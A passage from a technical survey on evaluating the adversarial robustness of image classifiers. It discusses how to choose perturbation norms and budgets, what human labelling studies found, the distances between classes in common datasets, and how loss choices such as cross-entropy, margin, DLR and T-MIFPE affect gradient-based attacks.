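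The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design as well as training. Still, ℓ∞ training seems to protect against ℓ1 attacks much better than no adversarial training does, but much less well than training on ℓ1 attacks directly. Both camps can be right if they are making different comparisons.

The third network in the table uses a method from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), who wanted one classifier to withstand several norms. At each step of the attack used in training, their method works out the best move under each norm and takes whichever raises the loss most. To score such a classifier, a tester sets a budget $\varepsilon_p$ for each norm and counts an image as robust only if it survives under all of them:

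$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{all}}=\frac1N\,\#\{\,i : r_p(x_i)>\varepsilon_p\ \text{for every } p\,\}.$$

The combined score, the share of images that survive every attack, can be much lower than any of the separate scores. If 60% of images survive the ℓ∞ attack and 50% survive the ℓ1 attack, the combined score can be anything from 10% to 50%, depending on how many images fail both. The average of the separate scores is 55% regardless of this overlap.

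On ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that the average score over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below the ℓ∞ score, and the worst case was 23.5 points below. Models trained for ℓ∞ were consistently weakest under ℓ1. Xia and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.565 under ℓ∞ to 0.035 once they also allowed ℓ1 perturbations. The size of any such drop depends on the ℓ1 budget the tester chooses. There is no correct way to convert a budget in one norm into a budget in another, and a large enough second budget can reduce any classifier's score to zero. Liang and colleagues, for instance, report that the perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network scored 0% under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200. They estimate a median ℓ1 radius of about 390 for a network of this kind, so the budget was about three times what a typical image could withstand. Rankings are less sensitive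 to the choice of budget when they use the whole range of budgets, but in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which ranks 30 defences that way, a high place under one norm still doesn't imply a high place under another.

Adding more norms still leaves out changes such as rotating a picture of a dog or shifting a pattern of stripes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that any single, easily defined kind of perturbation is probably insufficient, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues have since developed tests with "unforeseen" attacks, distortions of kinds that the classifier did not meet in training. These tests cover more kinds of change, but their results are less clear, because a defence can only be held to the distance and budget it was built for. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence promises robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial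 example within 0.1 in ℓ∞ is worth publishing, but it breaks the defence only if its ℓ2 length is also below 1.5.

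## Choosing the size of the budget

After choosing a distance, the tester has to decide how far the attacker may change the image. Most papers reuse a number from earlier papers. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. For ImageNet, they are 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.0 in ℓ2.

### Where the customary values come from

Most image files store each colour value in 8 bits, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 steps. Mądry and colleagues used this budget for CIFAR-10 in 2017. Researchers then commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on their network, which encouraged them to use the same budget. *RobustBench* adopted budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes), and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, describing these thresholds as "established in the literature". It gives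 no ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, where 3.0 is commonly used. Liang and colleagues took their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, and their ℓ1 budget of 12 from the code that Maini, Wong and Kolter published with their method for several norms.

None of these steps gives a reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, write that they know of no published reasons for the usual values, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) calls the choices arbitrary. The values are still in use. RobustBench, which uses them, is the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) labels 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 "medium", on a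 scale that runs from 2/255 to 32/255 in ℓ∞.

RobustBench offers one justification for its budgets, that they are small enough for the true label to stay the same throughout the allowed set. Liang and colleagues reply that this would support other values equally well, and they suspect that the choices are purely empirical. Their reply is logically sound, since a label that survives every change up to 8/255 also survives every change up to 5/255. The label argument sets an upper limit on the budget, but researchers still have to measure that limit and justify choosing a particular value below it.

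### Budgets that separate the models

A larger budget can reveal differences between models that don't show up at a very small one. For example, the five radii in the first section were 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and a second classifier might have radii of 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 on the same images. At a budget of 0.005, both classifiers score 80%, which is their ordinary accuracy. At 0.03, the first scores 40% and the second 80%. At 0.12, both score zero, so a budget can also be too large to show a difference.

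The useful range of budgets depends on the models being tested. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 40% at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, so the customary budget of 8/255 can't distinguish it from any other undefended network. To avoid this problem, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tried ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25/255 to 1/255 and chose 0.375/255, because at this level the attacks left the models in its pool with usefully different scores. This works for comparing models, but the change is less than half the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values, so saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

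The customary budgets also differ in difficulty from one distance to the next. Liang and colleagues estimated the robustness radii of 88 CIFAR-10 images for a perceptually trained network:

| Distance | Customary budget | Median radius | Budget divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.025 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.6 |

Probably more than half of these images would survive the ℓ2 test and fewer than half would survive each of the other two. The network would look strongest on the ℓ2 test mainly because the ℓ2 budget is the mildest.

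Some researchers choose the budget from the attack's success. *CausAdv* (2024), which presents a method for detecting adversarial examples, used a budget of 24 steps on CIFAR-10 to get a "meaningful attack rate". *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* turns the idea into a rule. It defines the success rate of an attack as

$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack at }\varepsilon}{\text{ordinary accuracy}}$$

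and picks the $\varepsilon$ that brings $\eta$ to a target value. An explicit rule is better than an unexplained number, but the resulting budget depends on the model that the tester uses to set it. If every model got its own budget this way, all of them would come out equally vulnerable by construction. The rule also takes no account of labels, and 24 steps is close to the budget at which Sharif and colleagues misled people as well.

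### Images whose true label has changed

A budget that is too large admits images that people would label differently. A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image counts as robust and is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this an invariance-based adversarial example, since the class has changed and the classifier's answer hasn't. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the smallest perturbation that changes the class has size

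$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where $O$ is the label that people would give and $\bot$ stands for "no recognisable class". A classifier that is robust at $x$ beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$ necessarily makes a mistake somewhere in the allowed set.

Lowering the budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ avoids the mistake but leaves other failures untested, because many larger perturbations, such as faint noise over the whole picture, don't change the label. Goodfellow ran into the same problem on MNIST, where a 7 can be closer to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people. With such a distance, one could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

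They then measured how often labels change on MNIST, where researchers usually test at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 or 0.3. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm searched slightly rotated and shifted training digits from other classes for the closest match, then used that match to build an altered digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

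| ℓ∞ budget | Labels changed, algorithm | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits' labels changed. An ℓ0 version of the algorithm changed 55% of the labels, and the successful examples had about 26 altered pixels on average.

These digits show that a network can be mathematically proven robust and still disagree with people about what an image shows. One network was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the algorithm made at this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is no longer desirable at a budget of 0.4.

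Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the digits whose labels had changed, even when the budgets were below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A robust network may therefore miss real changes of class even when the test budget is modest.

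They have less evidence for colour photographs, and most of it comes from other papers. They cite work in which an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain ("shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class), and work in which perturbations of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images of one class into another. In their own example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. All three perturbations are at least four times the usual budgets.

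### Distances between classes

Part of the ceiling on the budget can be calculated without human judgments. If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, a budget of $d/2$ or more puts the image halfway between them in both allowed sets. Any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for at least one of the two. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 puts the same uniform grey image in every allowed set, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on ten equally common classes.

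Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column below is half the smallest distance they found.

| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
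| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

All four budgets are below half the distance between classes, and Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier then exists for these images. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the image. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the altered image is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

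The result applies to the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on new ones. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) argues that separation only describes the immediate surroundings of known images, while a new image may be closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own. A nearest-neighbour rule would then misclassify the new image even without an attack.

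A bigger weakness of using class distances to choose a budget is that they can rule a budget out but can't show that it is safe. The gap between two classes contains images that appear in no dataset but that people can label. On MNIST the class distances would permit a budget of 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues changed between a fifth and a quarter of people's labels at that budget. On CIFAR-10 the distances would permit 0.1, the budget at which Sharif and colleagues lowered people's accuracy to 36%.

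### What people see at 8/255

Those human studies used budgets well above the CIFAR-10 standard. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked the standard itself in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and kept the 2,629 altered test images it misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled each one and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

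On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set at 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

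The 90% figure probably overstates the effect of the attack. People's average accuracy was only 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so roughly a third of their mistakes would have happened anyway with 32 × 32 pixel images. Not every invalid image shows a changed label either. In 39% of them, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object, so keeping the original label on them doesn't contradict human judgment. The study was also small, and the labellers were researchers on the project.

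Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness at this budget is impossible, whereas the distances measured by Yang and colleagues imply that a perfectly robust classifier exists. The two claims use different standards. A classifier could score 100% by keeping the original label for every perturbation within the budget, but it would then disagree with people about images that the perturbation has changed into something else. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from their training runs and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which they take as support for the human estimate. That support is weaker if a third of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack.

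The problem should grow as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily than images made by attacking ordinary ones. Fort (2025) adds later evidence in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images that an attack had altered within 8/255, and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are, because the two images were selected and the choice of answers was restricted.

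People can notice that an image has been altered and still label it correctly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a human trial in which people recognised altered images more than half the time at budgets of 4/255 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. The standard budget of 8/255 is therefore far from imperceptible. If a human operator might spot the attack, that is a reason to choose a budget below 4/255. Visible changes are acceptable when the test requires only that the image's correct label stay the same.

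### Different datasets and image sizes

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distances between classes under three norms, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. They used 10,000 images from each dataset except Tiny ImageNet, for which they used 98,139.

| Dataset | Image size | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.9 |
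| German traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.3 |

The traffic sign images have as many values as the CIFAR-10 photographs, but the closest pair of signs is a quarter as far apart in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, perhaps because some of the signs are very dark. Two signs with different labels are 0.90 apart in ℓ2, so their allowed sets overlap at the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and no classifier can be robust on both. In ℓ∞ the smallest distance is 0.07. Half of that is just under 9/255, so the budget can barely exceed 8/255.

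Risse and colleagues say that every classifier must trade accuracy for robustness once the budget reaches the full distance between classes, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The correct threshold is half that distance, because the sets of allowed perturbed images around two originals meet halfway between them. The smallest distance between classes also tends to fall as the sample grows, which probably explains why Yang and colleagues found 0.212 for CIFAR-10 while Risse and colleagues found 0.27 in a smaller sample.

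The ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of a perturbation depend on the image's resolution, even when the picture is the same. Copying each pixel of an image and its perturbation into a 2 × 2 block leaves the perturbation's ℓ∞ size unchanged, doubles its ℓ2 size and quadruples its ℓ1 size. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image in the same way to 224 × 224, the usual ImageNet input size, multiplies the ℓ2 size by 7 and the ℓ1 size by 49. The radii that Liang and colleagues estimated for two perceptually trained networks roughly follow this pattern. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-100, the median radius rose by a factor of 7.8 in ℓ2 and 54 in ℓ1, but only 1.15 in ℓ∞.

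By this rule, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet, so the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0 restricts the attacker slightly more. The ℓ∞ budget needs no adjustment for size, yet the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lets ImageNet models use whatever input size they were designed for and applies 4/255 to all of them, on the grounds that ℓ∞ limits each value separately. With ℓ2, a budget of 3.0 at 224 × 224 corresponds to about 5.1 at 384 × 384, so testing every model at 3.0 would be easier on those with larger inputs. The conversion is only approximate, since the attacker can also use finer patterns when an image has more pixels.

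The customary values give little guidance outside the usual benchmarks, for example on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used five collections of scans and microscope images, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, to study how much networks rely on "nonrobust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The budget determines which patterns count as nonrobust, so they ran the main experiments at 4/255 and repeated them at 8/255. At the larger budget, networks trained against attacks were slightly less accurate on unperturbed images, while networks trained only on nonrobust features did a little better on some collections and worse on others. The study's conclusions held at both budgets.

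That is a useful check on a scientific conclusion, but it doesn't show which budget suits a medical classifier, because nobody asked clinicians whether the altered images still supported the same diagnosis. The effect of the same budget also varied between image collections. At 4/255, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by 19 percentage points on tissue slides and by 6 on CT scans of organs. *SORA* (2026) used 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale microscope images, so that the changes would be imperceptible and the labels would stay correct. It kept 8/255 for its other datasets because earlier work had used it.

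### Fixing the budget before the test

The tester should choose the budget before attacking any of the models under comparison. Rankings can change with the budget, so a tester who chooses it afterwards can pick one that ranks a preferred model first.

If the application limits the attacker, the tester starts from that limit. An attacker who has to upload ordinary 8-bit files can't change a pixel value by less than 1/255, and one who has to get past a human operator probably can't use changes as large as 8/255. Many benchmarks aren't tied to an application. For these, the tester can measure the smallest distance between classes on the full dataset, after removing duplicates and wrong labels, and discard any budget that is at least half that distance. For the German traffic signs, this rules out an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

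The next step is to show people altered images at the remaining budgets. Attacks on an ordinary network are too weak a test, because they seldom change features that a person would notice. Attacks on a robust network are better, and so are images that someone has altered by hand to change the label. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, alterations made by hand succeeded more than twice as often as those made by the algorithm. The labellers should come from outside the project and should also see unaltered images, so that the tester can subtract the mistakes they would have made anyway. If none of 100 randomly chosen images changes its label, the true rate of label changes for images made in that way is probably below 3%.

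The tester then tries the budgets that passed the label check on a few reference models outside the comparison, to see which budgets separate good models from poor ones. If several do and the customary value is among them, it is a sensible choice because it allows comparison with published scores. If the customary value failed the label check, the tester can still report it next to the chosen budget and explain the choice in a sentence, such as "3/255, the largest budget at which our labellers' answers did not change".

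## Choosing the quantity to maximise

Once the distance and the budget are fixed, the tester has to choose what the attack should maximise. Gradient-based attacks need a surrogate loss, computed from the logits, because the classification error (1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if it is right) has no useful gradient. A gradient measures how a quantity responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and such a change almost always leaves a correctly classified image correctly classified. The error therefore stays at 0, and its gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. On the boundary between two classes, the error jumps and has no gradient at all.

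### The losses in common use

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The margin loss from the first section, $M=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, skips the softmax. Many papers call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who compared several objectives and found that the choice can dramatically change how well an attack works. Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

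$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ lists the classes from the highest logit to the lowest. It lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right, and it is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

Each loss also has a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$. The three versions are

$$\log p_t,\qquad z_t-z_y,\qquad \frac{2\,(z_t-z_y)}{2z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}-z_{\pi_4}}.$$

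The targeted DLR loss needs a new denominator because, with the old one, the loss would be a constant −1, with no gradient, when the target class ranks third. In a robustness test, the attack succeeds as soon as $z_t$ exceeds $z_y$, because the classifier then no longer predicts the true class, even if it doesn't predict $t$ either.

Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which logit is highest. Two models that differ only in this way classify every image the same and have the same robustness radii, so ideally an attack would treat them alike. The table shows how these changes affect each loss for an image with logits (30, 10, 5, 0), where the first class is the true one and the third is the target.

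| Loss | Original logits | Add 7 to each | Divide each by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0.237 |
| Margin | −20 | −20 | −2 |
| DLR | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −25 | −25 | −2.74 |
| Targeted margin | −25 | −25 | −2.5 |
| Targeted DLR | −0.909 | −0.909 | −0.909 |

Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the losses, but rescaling the logits changes all of them except the two DLR losses. This matters a great deal for cross-entropy but seldom for the margin losses, where rescaling multiplies the whole gradient by the same number and so doesn't change its direction.

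### Confident models and rounding

The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i .$$

If there are two classes and the true class's logit is 20 above its rival's, the rival's probability is $1/(1+e^{20})$, or about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the true class's probability falls short of 1 by the same amount. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away from it, so the true class's probability is rounded to exactly 1. The factor $p_y-1$ then makes the first term zero, while the rival's term is multiplied by only about $2\times10^{-9}$. The margin loss has the gradient $\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y$, whose factors are 1 and −1 however large the gap is.

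Croce and Hein point out that an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless until it becomes exactly zero. But if rounding removes one of the gradient's two terms, the sign can reverse well before that. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. The attacker should darken this pixel, because brightening it adds to the true class's lead. The exact gradient is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, so the attack darkens the pixel. The rounded gradient loses the true class's term and is proportional to 1, so the attack brightens the pixel instead.

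With two classes, this starts at a gap of about 17. At a larger gap, the rival class's term also disappears. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts this second threshold at about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic, 744 in 64-bit and 17 in 16-bit.

Targeted cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. When the model is confidently right, the gradient of this loss is close to $\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y$, which is the gradient of the targeted margin.

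A model's logit gaps can grow without the model becoming any more robust. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 turns a gap of 0.2 into one of 20 and changes no decision. Ordinary training also tends to widen the gaps, since a network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its cross-entropy further just by enlarging its logits. Defensive distillation trained the network with the logits divided by a constant and then removed the divisor for use, which left the logits much larger. This reduced the success rate of the attacks available at the time from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded on every image.

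Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with an ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. Accuracy was 79.67% under an attack with cross-entropy, which would make the network look almost perfectly robust, but 41.16% under one with targeted DLR. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made a cross-entropy attack far more effective. On another network, accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR.

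### How far to rescale

Dividing the logits by too much causes a different failure. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks and found two whose logits were so close to zero that no prediction had a probability above 0.51. On one of these, a cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 52%. When they rescaled the logits to a fixed range, the same attack reduced it to 18%.

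Rounding can't explain that failure. Because $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, the gradient can also be written as

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla(z_i-z_y),$$

so cross-entropy pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, weighted by their probabilities. When the logits are tiny the weights are almost equal, and the attack spends much of its budget on classes that have no chance of overtaking the true one. Larger logits shift the weight to the closest rival. In the three-class example from the first section, cross-entropy was highest at a corner that the model classified correctly. If the logits are ten times larger, cross-entropy is 0.56 at that corner and 0.75 at the misclassified one, and maximising it finds the error.

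An earlier loss called MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors") divides the logits by $\Delta$, the current gap between the two highest, and then applies cross-entropy. It treats $\Delta$ as a constant when computing the gradient. In T-MIFPE, Yu and colleagues instead multiply the logits by $c=t/\Delta$, choosing $t$ to keep rounding errors small.

While the image is still correctly classified, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes is $c(1-p_y)\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_1})$, with $p_y$ computed from the rescaled logits. The derivation assumes that rounding adds an error of at most $\epsilon_{\max}$, which is $2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then at most

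$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\left|c(1-p_y)\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_1})\right|}.$$

The gradient in the denominator doesn't depend on $t$, so the best $t$ is the one that maximises $c(1-p_y)$. A small $t$ makes $c$ small, and a large $t$ makes $1-p_y$ exponentially small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t^*=\frac{\Delta\,B(B-1)}{-S},\qquad B=\sum_j e^{c(z_j-z_{\pi_1})},\qquad S=\sum_j (z_j-z_{\pi_1})\,e^{c(z_j-z_{\pi_1})}.$$

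Both $B$ and $S$ depend on $t$, so this equation is solved numerically. With two classes it reduces to $t=1+e^{-t}$, which gives $t\approx1.28$ for any gap. At a gap of 20, the logits shrink to about a sixteenth of their size, the true class's probability falls to 0.78, and $c(1-p_y)$ is almost seven million times larger than without rescaling. Once the image is misclassified, a second rule sets $t$ to the largest value that keeps the true class's exponential from rounding to zero, with a minimum of 1. The attack recomputes $t^*$ before every step.

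Yu and colleagues then attacked 30 networks with each loss, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum. The AutoAttack scores for comparison come from RobustBench and took at least 4,900 steps. These are four of the CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network's training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 56.12% | 54.30% | 54.73% | 53.51% | 53.34% |
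| Neural level sets (Atzmon) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

For the first network, which was adversarially trained, replacing cross-entropy with T-MIFPE removed almost all of the overestimate. T-MIFPE gave a lower score than cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 networks and was within 0.01 points on the other. The margin loss was less consistent, doing worse than cross-entropy on all five MNIST networks and on three of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞. Changing the loss alone was not enough for the MMA network, where every loss left a score at least seven points above AutoAttack's. All these attacks were untargeted.

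The exact value of $t$ hardly matters. Plain MIFPE, which fixes $t$ at 1, came within 0.2 points of T-MIFPE on every network. We would expect this from the two-class case, where $t=1$ already gives 97% of the largest possible $c(1-p_y)$.

Rescaling changes the weights on the rival classes, which is a likelier reason than rounding for the gains on typical robust networks. In one of Yu and colleagues' illustrations, the true class has a logit of 3.8 and the rivals have 3.6, 2.5, 1.7 and lower values. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 62% of its weight on the closest rival, and dividing the logits by the gap of 0.2 raises that share to 99.6%. Rounding is probably not the main reason on these networks either, because Schwinn and colleagues found an average confidence of about 67% on most of theirs, which leaves $1-p_y$ millions of times larger than the rounding error.

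This can't be the whole explanation, because the margin loss puts all its weight on the closest rival and still did worse on most of the networks. The rescaled loss may also benefit from spreading its weight over several rivals while the gap is wide and concentrating it on one only as the gap closes.

### Why a good training loss can mislead an attacker

As the three-class example from the first section shows, maximising cross-entropy can miss an error even in exact arithmetic. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, traces this to a difference between what trainers and attackers need. If the classifier is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, and cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Therefore

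$$\mathbf 1[\text{wrong}]\le \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{\ln 2}.$$

Minimising cross-entropy is a sound strategy for training because it lowers an upper bound on the error rate. An average cross-entropy of 0.07, for example, guarantees an error rate of no more than about 10%. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy raises this bound, but that doesn't force the error rate to rise.

Robey's example compares a ten-class classifier's possible outputs on two altered images. On the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. It is right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. On the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. It is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first image and misses the error.

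Robey adds that cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires an unlimited number of classes. The top class out of $K$ has a probability of at least $1/K$, so a correctly classified image has a cross-entropy of at most $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The classifier is certainly right if the cross-entropy is below $\ln 2$ (0.69) and certainly wrong if it is above $\ln K$, but between these thresholds it could be either. With two classes the thresholds coincide, which removes this ambiguity.

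The thesis also concludes that adversarial training with cross-entropy attacks guarantees no improvement in robustness. This conclusion is too strong if the attack always finds the maximum. The highest cross-entropy in the allowed set is an upper bound on the error at every point of the set, so lowering it limits the worst-case error. Real attacks may miss the maximum, but that would remove the guarantee for any loss.

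### Attacking one wrong class at a time

Robey's remedy for the attacker is to take each wrong class $j$ separately and solve

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\big[z_j(x')-z_y(x')\big],$$

then keep the largest of the $K-1$ results. This is equivalent to looking for a misclassification directly. If some image in the allowed set is misclassified, some class $j$ beats the true class there, and the maximum for that $j$ is positive. If none of the maxima is positive, no class beats the true one anywhere in the set. (Robey counts a tie as correct. Under the convention used here, where a tie is an error, the test is whether a maximum reaches zero.) The argument makes no assumption about the network, whereas an earlier version of the result covered only linear functions.

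The largest of these maxima is also the maximum of the ordinary margin loss, since the order of maximising over images and classes doesn't matter. Separating the classes helps in practice because the ordinary margin loss has a kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes, and an attack that always targets the current highest-scoring wrong class may never explore the direction in which a different class would have given a higher loss.

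*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), the conference paper on which that part of the thesis is based, gives an example with two inputs and three classes. The logits are $z_1=-b$, $z_2=-a$ and $z_3=a$, the starting point is $(a,b)=(0,-1)$, the true class is 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8.

| Quantity maximised | Point reached | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
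|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1 (right) |
| $z_2-z_1$ | (−0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, 0.57, −0.57 | 0.92 | Class 2 (wrong) |
| $z_3-z_1$ | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3 (wrong) |

The two rivals lie in opposite directions, and cross-entropy is highest halfway between them.

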